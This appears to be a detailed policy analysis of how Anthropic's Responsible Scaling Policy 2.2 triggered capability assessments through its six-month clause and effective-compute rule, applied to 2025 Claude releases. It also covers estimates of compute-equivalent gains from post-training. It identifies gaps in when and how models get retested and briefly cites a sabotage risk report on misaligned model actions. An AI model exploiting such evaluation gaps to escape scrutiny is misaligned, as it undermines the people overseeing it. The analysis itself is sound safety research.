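A model passed a comprehensive assessment under version 2.2 if it was unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in "widely accessible" enhancements. Anthropic defined these as techniques available to a moderately resourced group, meaning they do not require large amounts of custom infrastructure or confidential information. The standard therefore depends on what capable outsiders could do, and Anthropic's private methods count only if it builds them into the model it releases.

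Suppose Heron's developer has a secret fine-tuning method that would raise its score to 30 of the 50 exercises, above the 28 that calls for stronger safeguards. The company has not used the method on the version it sells, and nobody outside could reproduce it. Heron could still pass the assessment if every widely accessible method leaves it well short of 28. This makes sense for a threshold about amateurs making weapons, because the danger depends on what amateurs and their helpers can get the model to do.

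The "widely accessible" wording makes much less sense for Anthropic's thresholds on AI research. A model would reach one of these thresholds once it could do the whole job of a junior Anthropic researcher who works remotely. The company most likely to use a model for that job is Anthropic, with its own infrastructure and confidential techniques. A model could be doing the job there while outsiders with ordinary scaffolds found it incapable. Yet Anthropic applied the wording to every relevant threshold. For AI research, it would have done better to test with the strongest methods it had.

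Private methods are also useful evidence for the other thresholds. If the developer's own experts can't get a dangerous result with their best techniques, outsiders probably can't either. Outsiders may discover a technique similar to a private one before the next round of testing, so an unpublished method that already works is a good starting point for the informal forecast of later gains.

The definition doesn't specify a budget for a "moderately resourced" group. It clearly includes chain-of-thought prompting and excludes training on thousands of specialised chips, but much of the work that matters now falls between the two. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from weights that anyone can download, so it didn't need to pretrain a frontier model, but it still needed far more money and expertise than most groups have.

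### Borderline cases

Anthropic expected its policy to contain some unintended ambiguities. In those cases, it would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive and try to clarify the wording in the next update. Several ordinary product decisions would have required that judgement.

Developers can replace the model behind a product without giving it a new name. Cursor, for example, trains Composer on users' interactions with it and ships an improved snapshot several times a day. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy would cover such snapshots whatever they were called, because its preliminary assessments applied to both new and existing models. Each assessment compared the model with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment, so a developer could not compare each snapshot with the previous day's and declare every change too small to matter. But Anthropic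 did not specify which snapshots to test, or how long a result for one would apply to its successors.

In August 2025, Anthropic updated Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.1. Its *System Card Addendum* (2025) concluded that the new model met neither criterion for being notably more capable than Opus 4, whose evaluations Anthropic had published in May. The policy therefore did not require new evaluations, although Anthropic ran some automated ones voluntarily. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.1 Is An Incremental Improvement*, also described the testing as optional. Anyone could check that six months had not passed, but the increase in effective compute was harder to verify because Anthropic's compliance statement asserts that it was below fourfold without giving a number.

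The criteria leave a larger gap when a developer builds a new model on old pretraining. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI used the base model of GPT-4o for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that post-training alone drove 18 months of gains. Whether or not that is true of OpenAI, Cursor says it did the same on a smaller scale with Composer 1.5, released a few months after Composer 1. If a developer had done this under version 2.2, the new model could have been much more capable without meeting either criterion, because effective compute measured during pretraining would have stayed the same, as it did for Heron, and six months might not have passed.

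The developer could close the gap by measuring the finished model instead, or the Responsible Scaling Officer could order an assessment, but the policy guaranteed neither. In version 1.0, Anthropic had counted only post-training that cost less than 1% of total training when it decided whether a model was dangerous. The six-month clause in version 2.2 had no such limit, so even a reinforcement learning run larger than the original pretraining would have counted as fine-tuning. By July 2026 Anthropic had a different policy and made a different comparison. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, compares the model with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

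The footnote to version 2.2 is much clearer about a new agent product built around unchanged weights, because it mentions agent scaffolding. Launching such a product contributes to accumulated progress even though the company has not trained anything. But it would not bring the next assessment forward, no matter how much the scaffold improved the model. It is unclear whether a company's own scaffold counts as widely accessible if the code is confidential but anyone can use the product for a monthly fee. It ought to count, since an attacker can use the scaffold without seeing its source code.

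Weights and scaffolds often change together. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained Composer with reinforcement learning, using a simulated version of its agent software. Testers who put such a model in a generic scaffold could underestimate what it can do in the product customers use.

Finally, a technique that outsiders publish counts even if the developer has not adopted it. Anthropic's calendar trigger applied whether or not the company used any new methods itself, and its testers had to consider what a realistic attacker could do, including one with stolen weights. They could not dismiss a new fine-tuning method just because outsiders had no lawful way to apply it to Claude.

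Anthropic left open how thoroughly testers should search for such techniques. Researchers publish far more prompts, scaffolds and training methods than any team could try, and many of them help only with particular tasks or models. The minimum in version 2.2 was basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. A team could do that and still miss a published scaffold that would have raised the model's score.

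## How the clock starts, resets and forces a new assessment

The six-month clause was one line in a longer procedure, and the other steps determined what happened after six months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) is a good example because Anthropic released several models while it was in force and reported how it applied the rules to them.

### From a preliminary check to a decision

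Anthropic first carried out a preliminary assessment "as needed". A model needed a comprehensive assessment if it met either condition for being notably more capable: the fourfold growth in effective compute or the six months of accumulated methods. Otherwise Anthropic considered further testing unnecessary.

Staff had to run tests to assess effective compute, but they needed only a calendar to tell whether six months had passed, and the answer would be the same for every model the company had. Taken literally, the rule had the odd result that a small, weak model that came up for a preliminary check in the seventh month would count as notably more capable than a much stronger one, purely because of the date. Anthropic presumably meant that after six months it could no longer assume its models were as limited as its last tests had suggested.

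The policy let the Responsible Scaling Officer add a comprehensive assessment but gave the officer no power to waive one that was due. However, it didn't specify when the six months began, so the officer or the chief executive could move the deadline by weeks by choosing the start date.

In a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to argue that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold. Staff identified the likely attackers, their routes of attack, and where they would need the model's help. They designed tests to show that the model lacked the necessary skills, and checked that low scores were not due to faults in the tests. They put the results, along with those of the realistic-attacker tests, into a Capability Report, and the officer and the chief executive based their decision on it. Before deploying the model, the two shared their decision with the board and the Long-Term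 Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults about the policy.

If staff could not make the case, Anthropic would act as though the model had passed the threshold. A retest could therefore change how the company treated a model already on sale. While it prepared the full safeguards, Anthropic might block some of the model's responses, send requests in one field to a weaker model, or make its monitoring more sensitive. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model.

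Staff can more easily meet the target of deciding within about a month when the calendar triggers the assessment, because they know the date six months ahead and can recruit trial participants early. When effective compute triggers it, they may learn from a preliminary check that the month has already begun. The policy did not require Anthropic to withdraw an existing model in the meantime. If an outsider found a dangerous way to use the model in the second month and the company didn't notice, the model could stay on sale under its old safeguards into the seventh month.

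The six-month interval also stayed the same however close a model had come to a threshold, although the officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model fell just short. Google DeepMind, by contrast, tested more often after Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an early-warning level for cyberattacks, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety policies. Testing more often near a threshold seems better, because a post-training gain that is harmless in a weak model could take a stronger one over the threshold.

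### What Anthropic tested in 2025

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, as Perrigo (2025) reported in TIME, together with a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table follows the company's larger models from there to Claude Opus 4.5. (It also released a smaller one, Claude Haiku 4.5, in October.)

| Model | Release | Days since Opus 4 | Trigger, in Anthropic's account of the release | Testing |
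|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | 22 May | 0 | None named | Comprehensive |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August | 75 | Neither met | Automated only, voluntary |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September | 130 | Neither met | Mainly automated, not required |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 186 | None named | Comprehensive |

The May assessment shows how much work a full round involves. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. The average score was 25% for people with only basic internet resources, 42% for those who also had Sonnet 4 and 63% for those who also had Opus 4. Biosecurity specialists from Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans and spent three days probing the models. One internal team wrote up the findings and another criticised them. The officer and the chief executive then applied the stricter ASL-3 safeguards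 to Opus 4 as a precaution and left Sonnet 4 at ASL-2.

Anthropic's explanation of that release said its policy required comprehensive evaluations before it released frontier models. The policy was looser than that, as the company showed less than three months later with Opus 4.1. A later edition of the Opus 4 card dates the addendum for Opus 4.1 to 5 August (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic ran no human trials of the model and no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get harmful help out of a model. It also commissioned no new tests from its government partners and skipped its staff survey. The automated scores barely changed. Opus 4.1 scored 0.48 on a set of creative biology questions, against 0.47 for Opus 4, and solved 18 of 35 security challenges instead of 16.

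Mowshowitz argued that some threshold is needed so that a trivial update doesn't trigger a full round of testing. He is surely right, given what the May round took. It is harder to say what should happen when several modest updates follow one another.

Sonnet 4.5 launched on 29 September, according to C# Corner's *Anthropic Releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* called it "our most capable model", yet it did not count as notably more capable under the policy. Both can be true if the gain was worth less than a fourfold increase in effective compute, but Anthropic published no figure to confirm this. Anthropic tested the model more widely than Opus 4.1, with automated evaluations for both ASL-3 and ASL-4 and a new staff survey. The biological tests again included no human trial. Anthropic compared the model with both Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but only the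 comparison with Opus 4 could show whether it was notably more capable under the policy, because Opus 4.1 had never had a comprehensive assessment.

Opus 4.5 did get a full assessment. Anthropic wrote that the model warranted one because it had performed strongly on many evaluations. That sounds like a judgement about capability, but the company didn't say whether effective compute had quadrupled or the officer had used their discretion, and it didn't mention that six months had passed. Opus 4.5 came out six months and two days after Opus 4, so staff must have begun the human trials well before the six months were up. They may have been counting from an earlier date, or they may have planned a full assessment for a flagship model regardless of the date. Anthropic didn't give the passing of six months as the reason for a full assessment in any of its accounts of these releases.

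The results for Opus 4.5 suggest that the difference between automated and full testing matters. On a range of biology tasks, the model did as well as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 or slightly better. In a trial with expert participants, however, it was more helpful than earlier models and led to substantially higher scores and fewer critical errors, though the remaining errors still left participants with protocols that would not have worked. These results don't show whether some of the gain had already arrived with Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5. The voluntary tests on those two models were mostly automated, and automated tests hardly detected the improvement in Opus 4.5.

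### When the six months begin

Anthropic promised a clarification in October 2024, but version 2.2 still doesn't say when the clock starts. It compares each model with the last one that "underwent" a comprehensive assessment, which suggests counting from the end of that assessment. The purpose of the clause suggests counting from an earlier date, when testers settled on the prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning they would use. Suppose they did this on 10 April and the company released the model on 22 May. The tests would not include a method published on 1 May, and if the clock started on 22 May, the method would not count towards the accumulated progress either.

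The choice also affects how far apart the decisions are. If a round of testing takes a month and the clock starts when the round ends, the next round begins six months later and the next decision comes after seven. If the clock starts when the round begins, the decisions are six months apart.

For the 2025 models, starting the clock a few weeks earlier or later would have mattered. Sonnet 4.5 would have needed a comprehensive assessment if the clock had started on or before 29 March. A start that early is possible but unlikely, because Anthropic trained Opus 4 on public information from as late as March and tested early versions during training. Anthropic finished the Opus 4.5 assessment by 24 November, which met the one-month target only if the clock had started on or after 24 April. If it had started in early April, the six months would have ended in early October, and Anthropic would have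 missed its target by about three weeks.

Opus 4.1 is a much easier case. Six months would have passed only if the clock had started by 5 February, so Anthropic's claim about the calendar holds on any reasonable reading.

A company could remove the doubt by publishing the date it stopped adding new methods to its tests. Anthropic (2025) did something similar in its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a study of whether Opus 4 might cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions. The report has an evidence cutoff of 20 August and a completion date of 26 October, 67 days later. A six-month clock that started at completion would therefore leave out more than two months of progress.

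### Whether each model has its own clock

A company with five models in service could count six months separately for each model, starting from that model's last full assessment, or keep a single clock for the whole company. The Future of Life Institute's summary refers to "models showing" six months of fine-tuning, which sounds like a clock for each model. The wording of version 2.2 fits a single clock better. Every preliminary assessment used the same baseline, and new elicitation methods accumulate for all models at the same time.

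On that reading, the assessment of Opus 4.5 in November 2025 restarted the clock for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, even though neither had to be retested. A company that fully assessed one new model every six months would never have to retest an old one just because time had passed. Anthropic's earlier practice of retesting only its most capable model had much the same effect.

Like that practice, a shared clock makes sense only if the model that staff test is the strongest in every relevant domain, but the strongest model can differ by domain. Even within a single training run, Anthropic found that some versions of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did better on weapons tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests, so as a precaution it compiled the best scores from any version.

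The same assumption caused a dispute in 2026, under Anthropic's next policy. The company wrote no new Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.8 because the model did not advance beyond Claude Mythos Preview. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this reasoning holds only if Opus 4.8 is not more capable than Mythos Preview in any relevant respect. It notes that Opus 4.8 scored higher on two chemical and biological evaluations, results that Anthropic discounted. Two results could easily be noise, but they are a reason to compare models in each domain before using one model's risk report to cover another.

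Sonnet 4 shows a more serious problem with a shared clock. Anthropic sold it under ASL-2 safeguards, while Opus 4.5 had the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. An attacker might well prefer a weaker model with fewer protections, but when Anthropic confirmed in November that ASL-3 was still enough for Opus 4.5, that did not establish whether ASL-2 was still enough for Sonnet 4.

Sonnet 4 was already capable enough in May for later improvements to matter. In the bioweapons planning trial, people who used it scored 1.7 times as high as those without it. Anthropic considered the risk acceptable up to 2.8 times, but thought the version in the trial was probably less capable than the one it released. Sonnet 4 also scored 0.635 on one of two long virology tasks. Anthropic had decided that it could rule out the danger below 0.5 and would treat it as present above 0.8, with further evaluation needed in between.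 Six months of better scaffolds could have moved Sonnet 4 closer to the 2.8 and 0.8 limits. Anthropic may have looked at the model again, but a policy with a shared clock did not require it to. A better rule would require a company to retest the strongest model at each level of safeguards.

### How often a new model arrives first

The gaps between the releases in the table are 75, 55 and 56 days. Anthropic kept up a similar pace in 2026, releasing Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in February, Opus 4.7 on 16 April and Opus 4.8 before the summer. The system cards for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 are dated 30 June and 24 July, and Anthropic's Transparency Hub (2026) lists Sonnet 5.5 as a September release. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, noted that these incremental updates were arriving more quickly. From May 2025 to September 2026, the company never went three months without releasing a new model.

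Most of the 2026 releases came after Anthropic dropped the six-month clause. The clock restarted with Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and would have run until about 24 May 2026, but version 3.0 replaced the policy on 24 February.

Under version 2.2, only a comprehensive assessment restarted the clock, so it kept running through the releases of Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. The calendar trigger therefore limited how long a series of small upgrades could continue without a full assessment, a use Anthropic had not mentioned when it introduced the clause. A company that releases a modest upgrade every two months could judge each one too small for a full assessment. The fourfold test should eventually detect the cumulative improvement, since the baseline doesn't move with each release, but it depends on an uncertain measurement that the company makes itself. Outsiders can roughly check the calendar limit.

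### Models that no release will cover

The clause matters more for models that won't be replaced soon. A company might stop releasing models for a while, because of a failed training run or a deliberate pause, and leave its existing ones in service. Outsiders would keep improving their prompts and scaffolds, and elapsed time would be the only automatic trigger for a new assessment.

Version 2.2 did not limit its assessments to models on public sale, so the clock also applied to models that only the company's own staff used. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if it kept a model for further training or limited deployment, it would likely share the evaluation details with a US government body instead of publishing them. The public would then have had no system card from which to check the timing.

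Staff may improve an internal model faster than outsiders could, because they build scaffolds for it every day. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it judged that the model could not do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company, and none of the 18 heavy users it surveyed thought the model could. Anthropic also considered it plausible that models with highly effective scaffolding were not very far from that threshold. If so, a tool that staff built in January could have mattered more than the next round of pretraining.

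A shared clock also works badly when the newly assessed model is weaker than an existing one. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but decided against a general release. It released Opus 4.8 some weeks later and still described Mythos Preview as its most capable model. By then Anthropic had a different policy, with its own arrangements for internal models. Under version 2.2, a comprehensive assessment of Opus 4.8 would also have restarted the six months for Mythos Preview, based on tests of a weaker model.

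## Putting post-training gains on a compute scale

In October 2024 Anthropic wrote that it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements. Davidson and colleagues had proposed one ten months earlier, called compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement as a post-training enhancement. Effective compute is also a multiple of training compute, so a developer could in principle multiply the two, apply the fourfold rule to the product and drop the calendar-time trigger. The published estimates are much too rough for that, but they show that the gains can be large.

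### How the conversion works

Let P(C) be the score of a model trained with compute C, and let P*(C) be the score of the same model with an enhancement. The compute-equivalent gain is the factor k that solves

P(k × C) = P*(C).

Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, started at 40% on its hacking exercises, and each doubling of compute would have added 5 percentage points. An enhancement that adds d points is therefore equivalent to multiplying compute by k = 2^(d/5). The new instructions in February added 4 points, equivalent to about 1.7 times the compute. The April fine-tuning added 6 points (2.3 times) and the June tools added 8 (3.0 times). The product of these multipliers is about 12, which is also the multiplier for the whole rise from 40% to 58%.

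With these numbers, the company would have acted sooner. By April, Heron had gained 10 points, equivalent to two doublings of compute, which was enough to trigger the fourfold rule.

However, k depends heavily on the shape of the curve. If the trend flattened above 50%, so that each further doubling added only 1 point, the June tools would equal eight doublings instead of 1.6. The total gain would be 2^10, or 1,024, although Heron would still complete the same 29 exercises.

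Noise in the scores also has a large effect on the compute estimate. If the fifty exercises are a random sample of similar tasks, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 7 points, and on the original curve 7 points correspond to a factor of 2.6 in compute. Running the same exercises before and after a change removes some of this noise, but February's 1.7-fold gain could still be due to chance.

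### The 2023 estimates

Davidson and colleagues searched published papers, rather than running their own experiments, for cases where a smaller model with an enhancement outperformed a larger model without it. The larger model's training compute divided by the smaller model's is a lower bound on the gain. For example, a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion weights, helped by a second model that picked the best of 100 solutions, beat a version with 175 billion weights on mathematical word problems. The larger version took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was at least about 26-fold.

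When they couldn't find such a pair, they sometimes used a scaling trend. In one experiment, people checked every step of the solutions used to train the model that picks answers, instead of only the final answer. This raised the score by 8 points. A model with about 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher. Assuming the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using 200^(8/20), or roughly 8, times the compute.

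The table gives some of their results. The cost per answer is a multiple of what the model cost to run before the enhancement.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; no significant gain on translation | 0.1% | 1x |
| WebGPT (web browser) | Over 13 on one question-answering test | 0.01% | 1x |
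| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | Up to 10x |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | Over 10 on one coding test | None | About 80x |
| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26 on one mathematics test | 0.05% | 200x |
| Fine-tuning on self-written programming puzzles | Over 22 on one coding test | 0.04% | 1x |
| Minerva (fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers) | About 5 on science and engineering; over 67 on mathematics | 10% | 1x |
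| InstructGPT (fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences) | Over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.31% | 1x |

Davidson and colleagues summarised their findings as gains equal to training with 5 to 20 times more compute, at less than 1% of the cost. That cost covers only the computation for fine-tuning. It excludes the added cost of generating answers and the human labour, which can be substantial. The step-by-step checking produced 800,000 labels, which would take more than a thousand hours even at five seconds each.

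The true gains may be smaller than these estimates, even though the method mostly gives lower bounds. Davidson and colleagues kept the highest ratio they found on each benchmark, and researchers tend to publish the tests on which their technique does well. The estimate for chain-of-thought prompting also relied on PaLM, a Google model whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size, which made it easier for the smaller, enhanced versions to match. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with better-trained models, the gain was only between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight datasets. Part of the difference arose because the tasks were less mathematical. On the eighth dataset, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the resulting figure of 0.05 is meaningless.

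These results are from 2023, and none of the base models is newer than GPT-4. Developers have since trained models to do much of what the prompts and scaffolds used to do, so asking a current model to reason step by step is unlikely to produce another ninefold gain.

### A later estimate for reasoning models

Nearly a year after OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same measure to reasoning training. Epoch AI fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and training compute of earlier GPT models. It used the curve to estimate the compute needed to match o1's score, then divided that by the training compute of GPT-4o, which OpenAI probably used to build o1. The gain was about 9-fold on a test of difficult science questions. Across several tests and model pairs, including two Claude models, the central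 estimate was about 10-fold, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely taken less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts.

Epoch AI also tried to separate the effect of the training from the effect of longer thinking, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended thinking. The two effects seemed about equal, so a tenfold gain would be the product of a little over threefold from each. With extended thinking, the model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text per answer, so the estimate includes the effect of extra thinking as well as training.

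The range from 1 to 100 is far too wide for a rule with a threshold of 4. Some of the uncertainty comes from missing information, since Epoch AI had to guess which model each reasoning model was built on. Better pretraining algorithms had also affected the curve, which Epoch AI thought could make the gain from reasoning look too small. A developer knows its own models' histories and could estimate the gain more accurately, but other problems would remain even with complete records.

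### Different gains for different tasks and models

A single enhancement can produce a large gain on one test and none on another, as Toolformer did. Gains from reasoning training vary less across tests but are still uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained four times as much on a set of competition mathematics problems as on the science questions. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

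A developer that wanted to use the measure for safety would need a separate k for each dangerous domain. Epoch AI expects reasoning to help most when a computer can easily check the answers. If so, a gain measured on programming problems might be a fair guide to hacking exercises, where a computer can check whether the model broke in, but it would be a poor guide to biological weapons, where experts have to grade the plans.

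Some gains also don't apply to the strongest models. Orca, a small model, gained about tenfold from training on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but a developer can't improve its best model this way without a better one to teach it. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, includes a similar caveat that effective compute doesn't distinguish between making an existing ability cheaper and extending what the best systems can do. Both can be dangerous, but making an existing ability cheaper matters mainly because it changes who can get it.

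Post-training gains also depend on the size of the model. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warns that some enhancements may depend on abilities that come with large amounts of pretraining. But *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) notes that OpenAI reported less benefit from fine-tuning GPT-4 than from fine-tuning GPT-3.5.

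When gains vary with model size, the definition of k becomes ambiguous. The usual definition is how many times more compute an unenhanced Heron would need to match the enhanced version, which gives k = 3 for the June tools. A developer could also define k by how much smaller an enhanced model could be and still match the original Heron. If the June tools didn't help any model smaller than Heron, this second definition would give k = 1.

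Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found a large effect of this kind in pretraining. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older type of neural network. The older network needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When a method's advantage grows with scale, they argue, progress can look exponential against one baseline and nonexistent against another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that results like this may also arise because researchers expected to keep scaling up, and so found methods that work best at large scale. People stuck with a fixed model, such as a set of stolen weights, would have good reason to look for different methods.

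A developer can test for this problem by trying a new scaffold on a small and a large model from one family, much as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) classifies new algorithms by comparing each with its predecessor at two levels of compute. But two models with equal compute may respond differently. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that the largest gains from reinforcement learning came from selecting among reasoning patterns, and that the pretraining data had to contain those patterns already. A k measured on one company's model may therefore be wrong for another's.

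### When there is no usable curve

Calculating k requires knowing P(C), the trend without the enhancement. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit a curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models, and no compute estimates for Gemini. This is mainly a problem for outsiders, because a developer knows how much compute it used and can train smaller models to get more data points for the curve.

Davidson and colleagues warned that a high gain can simply mean that extra training does little for a particular test. When they fitted a straight line to Minerva's results on difficult mathematics problems, they estimated a gain of 1,700 from fine-tuning. Adding a majority vote among the model's answers raised the estimate to 1.2 million. They thought some of these estimates were implausibly high and attributed this to the straight-line fit. A very large gain may also correspond to a training run that nobody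 could carry out because there isn't enough text.

Scaffolds raise a different difficulty, because a bare language model can't browse the web or run programs, however much compute went into it. No value of k would let it match an agent on tasks that require these things. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggested comparing one agent with another. Heron's developer could put larger models into the January setup and ask how large they would have to be to match Heron with the June scaffold. That seems sensible, but a developer testing its largest model has no larger ones to use.

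Changes in training have also made the compute scale less reliable. Because of the shift to post-training that Epoch AI described, a curve through GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 would show performance falling as compute rises. To produce a usable curve, a developer would have to hold post-training constant while varying pretraining, and no company sells models made that way.

### Adding enhancements together

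The three gains for Heron multiply to 12 only because the company measured each one on top of those before it. If testers had tried each change separately on the January model, they might have counted the same improvement twice, since the new instructions and the June scaffold both make Heron check the results of its commands. Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined gains usually fall well short of the product of the separate gains, but they could not test this because few of the papers they surveyed reported both.

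Gains from successive techniques can be irregular, as they were for AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming. Its developers added six techniques, one after another, to a model with 1 billion weights. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Three of the six steps lowered the score slightly, and most of the improvement came from two others. The individual gains might have been quite different if the techniques had been added in another order.

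Better evidence comes from pretraining. Gundlach and colleagues removed improvements from a small model both separately and together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a factor of 21.7, but the measured total was 7.9. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) found much less overlap among five changes to the training of small language models. The large gains mostly combined, and the interactions between pairs stayed below the threshold the study had set for practical importance. Both studies cover pretraining of small models, so neither can provide a discount rate for prompts and scaffolds.

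Gains from prompting can shrink quickly. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts for recognising psychological themes, such as gratitude, in text. Choosing the best combination of prompt elements raised accuracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.17 on average. Choosing good examples added another 0.03. Adding chain-of-thought prompting and written explanations after that lowered the average very slightly.

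Lifland and colleagues found one contrary case, on questions that require several searches. They estimated a gain of about 4 for ReAct, which has the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and about 400 for LATS. If these gains multiplied, the combination would give about 1,600, and the estimate was about 1,850. All three estimates come from extending a line through just two models, so the small surplus means little, but the methods evidently didn't cancel each other out.

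### An attempt to forecast the trend

A developer setting a safety buffer needs to know how much post-training will improve a model in the coming months. *Training Compute Thresholds* suggests that regulators could express such a buffer as extra pretraining compute, treating a model as if it had been trained with more compute than it was. They would need a rate of improvement to calculate the extra compute.

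Lifland and colleagues tried to estimate one for SaferAI, an organisation working on quantitative risk assessment. They were particularly interested in stolen and openly released models, which outsiders can keep improving for years. They counted techniques that cost at most 10% of the original training and made answers at most 100 times as expensive, and ordered them by publication date.

They first adjusted each gain to an "average task". WebGPT seemed to multiply effective compute by about 20 for answering questions, which they treated as two of five important kinds of task, so they gave it 20 × 2/5 = 8. They called this approach very naive, and multiplying by 2/5 is indeed an odd way to average a multiplier. If a method multiplies effective compute by 20 on two kinds of task and by 1 on the other three, the geometric average is 20^(2/5), or about 3.3.

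They then discounted overlapping techniques by raising the smaller gain to a power between 0 and 1. A method for retrieving text was worth 2 by itself, but it resembled WebGPT's browser, so they gave it an exponent of 0.2 and a combined total of 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. To combine the five types of enhancement, they ranked the totals from largest to smallest and applied a formula with steadily shrinking exponents:

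total = G₁ × G₂^M × G₃^(M²) × G₄^(M³) × G₅^(M⁴), with M = 0.6.

Their final totals were 169 for data, 161 for solution choice, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. With M at 0.6, the formula gives a gain of about 45,000 from these totals. They considered any M from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible, and the gain over that range varies from about 1,200 to 2.4 million.

The trend line through Lifland and colleagues' estimates rose tenfold a year, though changing M moved the rate from about fourfold to about fortyfold. Anthropic's informal estimate for the whole field, threefold a year, falls just below that range. Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take their number too seriously. It could be too low because they had surely missed some techniques, or too high because newer techniques tended to use more computation per answer, which made progress look faster than it would have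 been with computation held fixed. They also expected diminishing returns on any one model. For example, they thought nobody was likely to find enhancements that make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming.

They mainly concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments. They had also come to doubt the measure itself, especially over long periods, and recommended that future work focus on raw performance. That advice still looks right. The later estimate for reasoning models covers only one kind of training and doesn't show how enhancements combine.

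### What developers can track instead

General capability indices are the closest existing substitute for a common scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many tests into a single measure of capability and relates it to training compute. Such an index can show a post-training gain that leaves training compute almost unchanged, and it is less likely than a single test to run out of hard questions. But the paper's main method assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which the paper acknowledges may be false. A general index can also hide a jump in one dangerous skill when other skills change little, and it can't show the gain from a new scaffold until someone tests the old model with it.

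In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) track the best scores that post-trained models reach for a given amount of pretraining. They gathered about 5,000 existing results and tested more than 2,000 further models, nearly all with openly available weights. For each of six benchmarks, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98% of the models should fall below, then checked it against models from the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of these newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

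If the best scores rise while pretraining compute stays the same, methods have improved. Zhang and colleagues can re-estimate their curves with about a fifth of the usual testing effort, which would make regular monitoring practical. But the newer models in the sample often have new base models too, so a rise may come from better pretraining data rather than post-training. The tests follow one standard procedure, so they would miss most gains from outside scaffolds. None of the six benchmarks measures a dangerous capability, and a stable score on general knowledge questions is weak evidence that a model hasn't become better at hacking.

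A much cheaper option is to keep a log of the methods used in each assessment, including the prompts, tools, scaffold, fine-tuning data, number of attempts and amount of text the model could write per answer. Heron's developer could compare January's log with the techniques published since to see what it had not yet tried. The log would also show whether July's higher score came from a better method or just from allowing more attempts or longer answers. It can't show how much an untried method would add, and the number of new methods is a bad proxy for that, as AlphaCode's six steps show. The comparison would also miss any methods that outsiders haven't published.

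To measure the gain, the developer has to run the tests again. It can keep the January weights and exercises, apply the best current methods, and compare the scores. It should also repeat the original setup as a control. If Heron still completes 20 exercises with January's instructions but 29 with July's tools and fine-tuning, the difference comes from the new methods, not from a change in the grading or the practice network. Fine-tuning has to start from the saved January weights, since the version on sale may have changed since then.

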